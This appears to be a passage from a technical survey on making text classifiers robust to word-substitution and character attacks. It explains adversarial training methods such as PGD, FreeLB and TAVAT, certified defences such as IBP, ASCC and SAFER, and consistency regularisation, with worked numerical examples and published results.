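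Even with a good synonym list, some rewritten texts end up with the wrong label. In Jin and colleagues' test of TextFooler, people gave the original and the rewritten sentence pair different labels in 15% of cases. If 15% of A2T's rewritten texts had wrong labels, 2.5% of its training set would be mislabelled. These errors would do more harm than random ones, because the attack selects words that the model associates with another label.

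Wrong labels distort evaluation too. RoBERTa is generally more accurate than BERT, yet A2T-MLM's attack succeeded against it on 81.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 76.6% for BERT. Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa more often detects when a substitution has reversed the meaning and changes its answer, which the test counts as an error. A model that fails to detect the reversal can therefore appear more robust.

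### Friendly augmentation

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, attacked the SST-2 training sentences by word substitution and trained a new model only on the resulting adversarial texts. The model reached nearly 100% accuracy on these training texts but only about 15% on clean test sentences.

SST-2 has two labels, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 15% means the model usually chose the wrong label, probably because the attack had filled negative reviews with words the original model associated with praise, and positive reviews with words it associated with criticism. A model trained only on such texts can fit them by learning these associations in reverse.

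Zhu, Gu and colleagues then undid the last substitution in each text, which had changed the original model's prediction. If an attack changes "a dull mess" to "a slow mess" and then to "a slow jumble", and only the second change makes the model answer "positive", the friendly version is "a slow mess", which the model still classifies as negative. A model trained only on friendly texts reached about 93% on the clean test sentences, the same as one trained on the original texts.

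This also removes many wrong labels. If a substitution reverses the meaning, a good model is likely to change its prediction, and the method then undoes the substitution. Subtler changes of meaning can remain, because the method checks only the model's prediction and not the meaning of the sentence.

The contrast between 15% and 93% exaggerates the benefit. When a single substitution changes the prediction, undoing it restores the original sentence, so some friendly texts are clean data. In practice, researchers also keep the originals in the training set, which makes the difference much smaller. Clean accuracy was 92.4% without any added texts, 92.2% with ordinary adversarial texts and 92.7% with friendly ones. The test set has 872 sentences, so the gap between the two kinds of added text is about four sentences.

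### Adversarial training against several kinds of attack in Arabic

Most experiments on adversarial training use English text and word substitution. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested five BERT-type models that classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. They used six attacks:

- adding diacritics, the optional marks that show Arabic vowels
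- swapping letters for similar-looking ones
- changing spellings to imitate another dialect
- replacing words with suggestions from a language model
- replacing conjunctions
- paraphrasing the whole tweet

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 1–2% and lengthened training by 25–40%. It helped most against paraphrases and words suggested by a language model. For example, it raised the accuracy of MARBERT, a model pretrained on tweets in many dialects, by 48.4 points on the paraphrases.

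Attacks on individual characters still worked after adversarial training. Before it, AraBERT, which was trained mainly on formal Arabic, had an accuracy of 94% on clean text, 2% when the attacker added diacritics and 0% when the attacker swapped similar letters. Adversarial training raised the last two figures only to 22.6% and 20.9%.

The original tweets contained no diacritics, so deleting diacritics from every input would completely undo the diacritic attack without retraining. Letter swaps are harder to reverse because the substitute is an ordinary letter. For some attacks, cleaning the input may defend better than adversarial training and take less compute.

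Some of the large gains on paraphrases may come from learning to give wrong labels. Before adversarial training, the five models scored between 11% and 28% on a shared set of paraphrases that had not been tailored to any of them. Guessing between two equally common labels would give about 50%. When the predictions of five different models all tend to contradict the label, the paraphrase may well have changed the tweet's sentiment. The program that wrote the paraphrases was designed to summarise text, so it could also have left out the words that carried the opinion.

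### Projected gradient descent on embeddings

Instead of rewriting a text, an attack can shift its embeddings. A text of n tokens enters the network as n vectors, and a perturbation δ adds a small vector to each. No word changes, so the attack cannot turn "dull" into "great". Researchers assume that the label stays correct as long as δ is small.

The standard way to find a harmful δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers first used for adversarial training on images. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write each step as

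new δ = P( δ + α × g / ‖g‖ )

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and ‖g‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing g by its length keeps only the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so every step has length α. The projection P leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks it to length ε. Although the method is named for descent, these steps increase the loss. Training then updates the model's parameters to lower it.

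Suppose δ has two entries and starts at (0, 0), the gradient is always (3, 4), α is 0.04 and ε is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so the first step gives (0.024, 0.032). The third step gives (0.072, 0.096), whose length of 0.12 exceeds ε, so the projection shrinks it to (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1.

Three settings determine the strength of the attack:

- **Step size (α)** is the distance that δ moves in each step. Large steps cover more ground but may overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only near the current point.
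- **Number of steps (K)** determines how often the attack recomputes the gradient. Each step needs another pass forward and back through the network, so ten steps make training roughly ten times slower.
- **Norm limit (ε)** is the greatest permitted length of δ. It has no effect if K × α is too small for δ to reach it.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues describe this attack as strictly stronger than one on words, because it can shift embeddings in ways that no substitution can. But it can be weaker when ε is small, because the permitted region may exclude the embeddings of synonyms that a real attacker would use.

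In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on SST-2 against a version of TextFooler with strict quality requirements for its rewritten texts. PGD training, which perturbs the embeddings, raised accuracy under this attack from 19.9% to 29.4%. Under TextFooler without those requirements, accuracy fell slightly, from 11.8% to 10.9%. Training on small embedding perturbations may therefore help against close rewordings but not against looser ones.

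### FreeLB and TAVAT

Ordinary PGD training uses only the final perturbation to update the model. This wastes computation, because the pass that gives the gradient for δ can also give the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB, the method of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, collects the parameter gradients from every step and makes one update with their average. With three steps, this amounts to training on

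( L(δ₀) + L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) ) / 3

where L(δ) is the loss on the text with perturbation δ, and δ₀ is a small random starting perturbation. The model learns from several versions of each text, some close to the original and others further away.

FreeLB was designed to improve performance on ordinary text, not to resist attacks. It raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8.

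*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) adapts FreeLB to reuse perturbations when the same token appears in different texts. FreeLB starts from a new random perturbation each time, so it doesn't reuse what it computed for "excellent" in an earlier review. TAVAT stores one perturbation for each token in the vocabulary, starts from it whenever the token appears, and saves the updated version after the last step.

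TAVAT also scales the perturbation of each token separately. At every step, it multiplies a token's perturbation by

length of this token's perturbation / length of the longest perturbation in the text

If three tokens have perturbations of length 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the factors are 1, ½ and ¼. The attack therefore concentrates on the tokens it has already moved furthest, which are usually those with the most influence on the loss. A norm limit still applies to the text as a whole, and TAVAT adds a second, ordinary FreeLB perturbation. BERT-base reached 80.9 on GLUE with this method.

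The gains were largest on small datasets. On RTE, which has only about 2,500 training pairs, BERT's accuracy in Li and Qiu's experiments was 63.5% with ordinary training, 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with TAVAT. On QQP, which has about 364,000 pairs, it was 90.9%, 91.4% and 91.6%. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when there were few images. With little data, the perturbations seem to prevent the model from relying on accidental details of its training texts.

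Xu and colleagues perturbed the model's parameters as well as the embeddings. At each step, their method shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so that training favours solutions that still work after small changes to the network. On SST-2, this raised accuracy under the unrestricted TextFooler from 11.8% to 31.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. On AG News, a collection of news articles, it did no better than their combination of FreeLB with an existing method of perturbing parameters.

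### How step size balances robustness and accuracy

FreeLB and TAVAT improved clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, suspected that this was because the text methods had used small perturbations. They tried larger ones and explained the results by working out what the adversarial loss contains.

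Let x₀ be the embedded text and xₜ the perturbed version after t steps. To simplify the algebra, they leave out the norm limit and the division by the gradient's length. Each step is then

δₜ = α × gₜ

where δₜ is now the change made in step t alone, and gₜ is the gradient at the previous point. When the step is small, the loss is close to a straight slope, so the increase is about the gradient multiplied by the step:

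L(xₜ) ≈ L(xₜ₋₁) + gₜ · δₜ

Because gₜ equals δₜ / α, the last term is ‖δₜ‖² / α. Adding up the increases over k steps gives

L(xₖ) ≈ L(x₀) + (1/α) × ( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖² )

The loss on the perturbed text is therefore roughly the clean loss plus a sum of squared perturbations. FreeLB averages the loss over the steps, so its sum is weighted. The first perturbation affects the loss at every step and so counts in full, while the last affects only the final loss. Zhu, Liu and colleagues give perturbation i a weight of (k − i + 1) / k. With three steps, the weights are 1, ⅔ and ⅓, whereas in PGD all three are 1.

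For example, suppose the clean loss is 0.20, the gradient always has length 2 and α is 0.04. Each step has length 0.08 and adds 0.08² / 0.04, or 0.16, to the loss. After three steps, the PGD loss is 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68, and the FreeLB loss is 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52. So PGD puts more weight on robustness relative to clean accuracy. The original FreeLB puts even less weight on robustness than the version calculated here, because it includes the starting point in its average and leaves out the final perturbation, which would make its loss 0.36.

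Since δₜ is α × gₜ, each ‖δₜ‖² / α in the extra term equals α × ‖gₜ‖². Adversarial training therefore penalises large gradients, meaning a loss that changes quickly when the embeddings change slightly. The step size α sets the strength of the penalty. Training is almost the same as ordinary training when α is tiny, but the penalty can outweigh the clean loss when α is large.

Unlike the derivation, PGD in practice divides by the length of the gradient, so each step adds about α × ‖gₜ‖ to the loss. This still penalises steep gradients, but it is no longer a sum of squared perturbations. The straight-slope approximation also becomes less accurate as the steps get larger, although Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that the approximate loss stayed close to the real PGD loss while training BERT on SST-2.

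The approximation helps explain their earlier experiments, in which they trained BERT on SST-2 with step sizes from about 0.01 to 0.07. Small steps barely changed accuracy under attack. Larger steps raised it but lowered clean accuracy. At a step size of 0.04, for instance, PGD training raised accuracy under TextFooler by about 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 3. With very large steps, training no longer converged. FreeLB tolerated larger steps than PGD, while PGD reached higher accuracy under attack, as the weights in the two formulas would suggest.

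The number of steps an attack takes to cover a given distance also affects robustness. Zhu, Liu and colleagues kept K × α, the number of steps times the step size, at 0.4 and varied the number of steps from two to seven. Five or six steps gave the most robust models.

The sweep explains why earlier papers reported better clean accuracy from the same methods. They used about three steps, at the mild end of the range. Zhu, Liu and colleagues use the expansion to design a method that learns how much weight to give each step. But even with the loss split into two terms, robustness and accuracy remain linked, because both terms depend on the same parameters.

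### Combining friendly texts with embedding perturbations

A model may not need large perturbations if training starts from texts already close to the decision boundary. Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested this by applying embedding perturbations to friendly texts as well as to the originals. In the 30-step setting, they used FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB with more steps and no norm limit. The table gives BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2, followed by its accuracy under TextBugger, an attack that combines misspellings with word substitution.

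| Training texts | No embedding perturbation | One step | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.4% / 38.5% | 92.5% / 39.6% | 93.4% / 47.4% |
| Originals and adversarial texts | 92.2% / 42.0% | 91.3% / 42.7% | 90.9% / 51.5% |
| Originals and friendly texts | 92.7% / 44.4% | 92.8% / 49.0% | 92.7% / 53.8% |

With friendly texts, one step of embedding perturbation gave slightly more robustness than 30 steps on the original texts alone, with a small fraction of the computation. Clean accuracy fell further as the number of steps grew with ordinary adversarial texts, but not with friendly texts. The advantage of friendly texts depends on the attack, however. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 46.7% with ordinary adversarial texts and no embedding perturbation, compared with 45.8% with friendly texts and one step.

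Zhu, Gu and colleagues generated the friendly texts only once to save time. The decision boundary moves during training, so a text that starts close to it may not stay close. They acknowledge this weakness, but generating new texts for every update would lose much of the time saved.

Robustness and clean accuracy can also rise together, as they did with 30 steps on the originals (top row of the table). With 50 steps, clean accuracy fell to 92.0%, and accuracy under TextFooler was no higher than with 30. The trade-off in the step-size sweep therefore seems to begin only above a certain perturbation strength. Beyond that, stronger perturbations can reduce clean accuracy without adding robustness.

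### Robust overfitting

Longer or stronger adversarial training can also fail because the model memorises the attacked training texts. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, a related method based on information theory. They measured the loss under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. The loss fell to nearly zero on the training texts within a few epochs but kept rising on the test texts.

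Zhu and Rao then attacked the training texts again from new random starting points. The models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still classified almost all of them correctly, so they were robust to more than the exact perturbations used in training. But when the attack took more than the ten steps used in training, accuracy on these texts dropped sharply. The models had adapted closely to both the training texts and the strength of the attack used in training.

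Loss can rise without an equally large fall in accuracy. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. If it becomes confident in a wrong answer and gives the correct label only 1%, the loss is 4.6, although the model may have been wrong in both cases. Part of the rise may therefore come from the model becoming more confident in answers that were already wrong.

The usual remedies for overfitting did not help much. Moderate dropout reduced the loss under attack on the test texts but did not stop it from rising. Very heavy dropout stopped the rise, but accuracy under attack was low throughout. Weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, had little effect at low settings and reduced accuracy under attack at high ones.

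Flooding worked better. This technique stops the training loss from falling far below a chosen level b by replacing it with

|loss − b| + b

With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16. Lowering the original loss would increase the new one, so training raises the original loss back towards 0.1 and no longer pushes the model to fit every attacked training text perfectly. With flooding, the loss on the test texts under PGD stayed low, and accuracy under PGD improved.

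Protection against PGD extended only partly to word-substitution attacks. On SST-2, flooding raised accuracy under TextFooler from 8.9% to 11.9% for FreeLB but lowered it from 14.6% to 11.2% for TAVAT. On AG News, with a more advanced model, flooding raised FreeLB's accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered TAVAT's by 4.5 points. Flooding without adversarial training gave no consistent protection.

The FreeLB models classified roughly 80% of SST-2 test sentences correctly under PGD but only about 9% under TextFooler. PGD took ten steps of length 0.01, so it could move the embeddings by at most 0.1, well below the norm limit of 1. A model can resist every perturbation that such an attack finds and still fail when an attacker replaces a few words, because the new words' embeddings may lie well outside the region that the attack searched.

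## Robust optimisation over every permitted change

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the changes that its attack happens to find. Robust optimisation starts from the full set of permitted changes and looks for the parameters that do best against the worst of them:

minimise over θ: average over training texts of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

This formula expresses the ideal that adversarial training approximates, where θ is the model's parameters, x is a training text, y is its correct label, S(x) is its perturbation set and L is the loss. Researchers call it a min-max objective because it minimises the average of the maximum loss on each text.

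Nobody can compute the inner maximum by trying every version of a text, because there are too many. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives the average number of versions of an IMDB review as 6¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁸⁴. A review with 108 replaceable words and five synonyms for each would have that many. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives a median of 10³¹. Checking even that many, at a billion versions a second, would take more than 300 trillion years.

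### Searches, bounds and distributions

An attack approximates the inner maximum by searching for a permitted version of a text with a high loss. The loss on that version can't exceed the maximum, so it is a lower bound. The alternative is to calculate an upper bound, a number that the loss provably never exceeds on any permitted version.

With two labels, a prediction is correct when its loss is below 0.69, the loss at a probability of 50%. Suppose the highest loss over all permitted changes to a review is 0.60, so none of them can cause an error. An attack might find a version with a loss of 0.45, but this doesn't rule out errors on the versions it didn't try. An upper bound of 0.65 on the loss would prove that the model is robust on this review, while a looser bound of 0.90 would not, even though the model is equally robust in both cases.

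A model's true robust accuracy is therefore at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. Training on a loose bound trains the model against losses that no real text would produce, which may lower clean accuracy.

Distributionally robust optimisation addresses a different problem, uncertainty about which texts the model will meet. Its objective is

minimise over θ: max over distributions Q in U of [ average loss on texts drawn from Q ]

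where U is a chosen set of distributions, such as every possible mix of a few known groups. Suppose a training set contains 900 film reviews with an average loss of 0.1 and 100 restaurant reviews with an average loss of 0.9. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, 0.18. The worst mix consists entirely of restaurant reviews, so distributionally robust optimisation works on the 0.9 until film reviews become the harder group.

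The words stay the same in this example, and the resulting model may be as vulnerable to synonyms as any other. The two objectives are the same only if U consists of the distributions an attacker could create by replacing each text with one of its permitted versions.

### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues calculate an upper bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), a technique that researchers had already used on image classifiers. The attacker may replace every word in a text at once, each with one of up to eight close neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. IBP then works in three steps:

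1. For each word, collect its own vector and those of its permitted substitutes. Record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer could take, given the ranges in the layer before.
3. Repeat this up to the output. If the lowest possible margin of the correct label over every other label is above zero, no permitted substitution can change the prediction.

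Take the review "gripping but slow", and suppose that the network represents each word by a single number and ignores "but".

| Word | Its value | Permitted substitutes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | 0.9 | exciting (0.8), tense (0.4) | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| slow | 0.3 | unhurried (0.1), sluggish (0.5) | 0.1 to 0.5 |

One linear layer calculates the margin of "positive" over "negative":

margin = 2 × (value of the first word) − 1 × (value of the second word) + 0.1

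The original review has a margin of 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6. To find the lowest possible margin, IBP combines each positive weight with the bottom of its range and each negative weight with the top:

lowest margin = 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4

The model therefore classifies all nine versions of the review as positive, and IBP proves this without checking them one by one. The bound is exact here because "tense but sluggish" has an actual margin of 0.4.

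The bound is usually loose with longer vectors. Suppose "decent" has the vector (1, 0), and its only substitute, "fine", has the vector (0, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which match neither word. If the margin is the sum of the two coordinates minus 0.5, it is 0.5 for both words, but IBP gives a lowest margin of −0.5. The model is robust, but IBP can't prove it. Such a box may also contain the vectors of words outside the list, including antonyms, and the model then has to classify them the same way as the original word.

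Training can make the bounds tighter. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst loss

where κ sets the weight on robustness. They start with boxes of zero size and enlarge them gradually, because starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. The network also learns a layer that transforms each word vector before IBP draws the box, so that synonyms fit into a smaller one. Without this arrangement, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the IMDB reviews that they had set aside for tuning.

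### Certified and clean accuracy on IMDB and SNLI

Jia and colleagues compared IBP training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly reworded copies of each training text. They used IBP to measure certified accuracy, and also measured accuracy under a genetic attack, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising rewordings. The table gives results in per cent for a convolutional network (CNN) on IMDB and a simpler network, which adds up word vectors and ignores their order, on SNLI.

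| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| IBP | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

True robust accuracy lies between the two figures for each model. It is known almost exactly for the IBP-trained CNN, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the CNN trained with augmentation. Augmentation came much closer to IBP under attack on SNLI, where the attacker may change only one short sentence and random rewordings cover more of the possible changes.

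Proofs are also fast once the model is trained. Certifying 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5 seconds, whereas the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. But each training epoch took two to four times as long as normal.

IBP training reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, because the robust CNN classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, a lower share than the normal CNN got right on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. This is the opposite of the robust overfitting seen with FreeLB and TAVAT. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might recover some of the lost accuracy.

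How loose the bounds are depends heavily on the architecture. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates an internal state, reached only 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that a recurrence can make IBP's bounds grow even while the state shrinks. In one example, each step rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. IBP has to enclose the rotated square of possible states in a larger upright square, so its box grows by 20% per step. After 20 words, the actual uncertainty has fallen below 4% of its original size, but the box is 38 times as wide as at the start.

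Some newer recurrent networks, such as Mamba and minGRU, avoid this problem because they multiply each number in the state by its own non-negative factor, without any rotation. For these networks, Xie and Alanwar prove that the recurrence adds no looseness beyond what arises in calculating the factors. Certified training could still reduce clean accuracy, however. When they trained small models so that their certificates would hold however many times an attacker repeated a passage before the text, minGRU-type models kept clean accuracy above 80% in every training run, but Mamba's fell below 78% in two of three runs.

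### ASCC and the convex hull of synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues replace the box with the convex hull of the synonym vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For two words, the hull is the line segment between their vectors, and for three it is usually a triangle. The coordinates of every point on the segment between "decent" and "fine" add up to 1, so the margin in the earlier example is 0.5 everywhere in the hull.

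Each point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonym vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches for the weights that most disturb the model's prediction. It follows the gradient for ten steps, much like a PGD attack on embeddings, but the constraints on the weights keep the perturbed vector inside the hull.

An even mixture of "decent" and "fine" is not a word that an attacker could type. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the attack's objective, the entropy of the weights:

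entropy = − sum of (weight × log of weight)

ASCC's search for perturbations penalises the entropy of the word weights, which is 0 when one word has all the weight and 0.69 for an even mixture of two, so the search favours points close to real words. Adversarial training then minimises the loss on the original text plus a consistency penalty, which is four times a measure of the difference between the predictions on the original and perturbed texts.

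The following table shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under the genetic attack, in per cent, from the experiments of Dong, Ji and colleagues.

| Model and data | Normal | IBP | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 88.5 / 1.0 | 76.8 / 64.7 | 82.5 / 79.0 |
| CNN, IMDB | 87.2 / 7.0 | 81.0 / 75.0 | 81.7 / 78.2 |
| Word-sum network, SNLI | 80.1 / 28.8 | 79.4 / 75.0 | 77.2 / 76.3 |

ASCC's advantage is greatest for the LSTM, where boxes work worst. On SNLI it was slightly more robust than IBP but lost more clean accuracy. ASCC doesn't guarantee robustness on any text, because its hull covers every permitted substitution but a search of ten gradient steps may miss the worst point in it.

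Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from defending against mixtures that match no word. Adding the entropy penalty raised the CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB from 80.6% to 82.2%, and its accuracy under PWWS, an attack that substitutes words greedily, from 61.6% to 75.7%. BERT lost much more clean accuracy on IMDB, dropping from 92.2% to 77.5%, while its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%. Although BERT was pretrained and had a better starting point, it ended up less accurate on clean text than the LSTM.

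A much simpler defence is to give all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them can't change the model's output. But synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words fell into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong, Ji and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on IMDB and measured 71.3% accuracy both with and without an attack.

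### SAFER and random substitution

Randomised smoothing reduces the effect of swapping synonyms but does not eliminate it. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words in an input with related words, classifies many such versions with a base model, and returns the most common label. The base model is also trained on randomly reworded texts so that it classifies them more accurately.

The random replacements for a word come from its K closest relatives in its chain of synonyms. If an attacker swaps "film" for "movie", the vote changes only to the extent that the two words have different sets of replacements. Let q be the share of replacements that a word has in common with its least similar permitted synonym. Ye and colleagues prove that no attack can change any label's share of the vote by more than

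Q = 1 − (product of q over the words that the attacker may replace)

The winning label loses at most Q and the runner-up gains at most Q, so the prediction is safe if the winner's lead is greater than 2Q.

Suppose "positive" wins the vote by 90% to 10%, a lead of 0.80. If the attacker can replace three words and q is 0.95 for each, Q is 1 − 0.95³, or 0.14, and the lead is well above what a certificate requires. With twenty such words, Q is 0.64, and even a unanimous vote would not give a certificate. Long texts therefore need sets of replacements that overlap almost completely.

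A larger K increases the overlap. When a chain has fewer than K words, all its members share the same replacements, and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. But a larger K also adds noise, because it brings in words that are less closely related to the original. Ye and colleagues measured both effects with a CNN on IMDB:

| Number of replacements (K) | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
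|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

At K = 1,000, nearly every correct answer comes with a certificate, but the noise destroys much of the information in the reviews. At K = 100, clean accuracy is almost as high as at K = 20, so the defence loses far less clean accuracy than IBP did. However, it must run the model many times for each prediction, and its certificates hold with high probability, not certainty.

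SAFER needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any architecture. With BERT it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, whereas an undefended BERT was 91% accurate on clean text and 20.1% accurate under the TextFooler attack. The IBP baseline in the same experiments certified 79.74%. Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2% for IBP, and the figures differ partly because Ye and colleagues used a different synonym list.

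The certificate covers only the substitutions on that list. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) report that TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT with SAFER on IMDB from 93.5% to 9.5%, slightly below the 10.3% of an undefended BERT. TextFooler accepts substitutes with a cosine similarity of 0.7, while Ye and colleagues required 0.8, so an attack can easily fall outside the certified set. Differences in implementation may explain some of the contrast, but an attacker can use words outside the defender's list. Extending the list would protect against more attacks but would loosen the bounds or make the votes noisier.

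### Certified robustness for text since 2025

Recent methods try to lose less clean accuracy or to cover changes that the first methods ignored. Bouri and Saoud limit how quickly a model's outputs can change with its inputs. If an output changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in some input, shifting that input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2. Their training loss includes the sum of these limits over all pairs of inputs and outputs. A CNN trained this way had 90.2% clean accuracy on IMDB, compared with 89.7% for normal training and 81.7% for IBP.

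The paper also reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, but this figure is accuracy under a particle-swarm attack, not the share of reviews on which the model is proven robust. The results therefore don't show that certified robustness now comes without trade-offs.

In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. They report 90.7% accuracy under attack for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, and a gain of 23.4 points over the earlier method. The 90.7% counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the model withstood the attack on about 57% of all texts. The earlier method had 72.8% clean accuracy and scored 67.3% under the same attack, on test texts that Bouri and Saoud describe as randomly sampled. If that sample included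 misclassified texts, the gain would be a loss of about 10 points.

IBP, ASCC and SAFER assume that the number of words stays the same. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify convolutional networks against inserting, deleting or replacing characters. They calculate the most that one edit could change the margin and divide the actual margin by it. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, the prediction is guaranteed against two edits. The method needs only one run of the network, but on AG News it certified only 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Allowing any character anywhere gives the attacker far more freedom than a short list of synonyms, and the bound has to hold for the worst edit to any possible text.

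For large language models, most certificates rely on randomised smoothing because it needs no access to the model's internals. These certificates typically allow the attacker to replace a few words with anything, while SAFER allows any number of replacements from a list. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a detector of harmful requests built on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens.

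The type of noise affects accuracy here as well. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces words with synonyms and discards versions whose meaning has drifted, whereas an older method replaces words with blanks. On SST-2, clean accuracy was 91.0% with CluCERT and 84.2% with blanks. In a separate test with ChatGPT-3.5, the average number of word changes certified on SST-2 rose from 1.24 to 1.58. But a language model first shortens each text to its most informative words, and the certificate applies to changes in the shortened version. Changing one word of the original could alter which words are kept, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the text a user submits.

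Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *CertMoE* that existing certificates can fail in practice for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. On SST-2, standard attacks found adversarial examples inside the supposedly safe region for more than 30% of certificates. The researchers' own method also certifies which subnetworks the model may use. It reduced these violations, in some cases to zero, but took about twice as long to run.

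They attribute the failures to changes in routing, since altering a few words can send tokens to different subnetworks. But a smoothing proof like the one in SAFER treats the model as a black box, so routing alone should not invalidate it. Violations could also come from using too few random samples, or from attacking a single run of the model, which a certificate for the majority vote does not cover.

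## Consistency regularisation and the risk of ignoring real changes in meaning

Consistency regularisation compares the model's output on a changed text with its output on the original, not with the correct label. For one training text, the loss is

−log p(y | x) + λ × D( p(x), p(x′) )

Here x is the original text, y is its correct label and x′ is the changed version. p(x) is the set of probabilities the model gives to all the labels, and p(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct label. D is a divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on clean text, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

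Most methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over labels of P × log(P / Q)

The result depends on the order of P and Q, so some methods compute it in both orders and add the two values. The penalty doesn't contain the label y, so it also works on unlabelled text.

### The same answer or the correct answer

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a review and 0.6 on a reworded version. With λ = 1, the penalty is

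0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

Adversarial training uses the cross-entropy on the reworded version, −log 0.6, which is about 0.51. The table adds three more cases.

| Probability of the correct label, original → reworded | Consistency penalty | Adversarial cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 → 0.2 | 0 | 1.61 |
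| 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

When the model is right about the original, both losses push its output on the reworded version towards the correct label, but the penalty stops at 0.9 while the cross-entropy continues towards 1. In the third row, the model makes the same mistake on both versions, so the penalty is zero. In the last row, the model gets only the reworded version right, and the penalty pushes that output back towards the mistake.

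The clean loss still corrects mistakes on labelled training texts, so stable errors are a bigger risk on unlabelled texts and on texts unlike the training data.

The model can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident about the original. If both outputs in the second row were 0.75, the penalty would disappear, but the clean loss would rise from 0.11 to 0.29. Some methods prevent this by treating the output on the original as a fixed target, so that only the output on the changed version moves.

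### Where the changed version comes from

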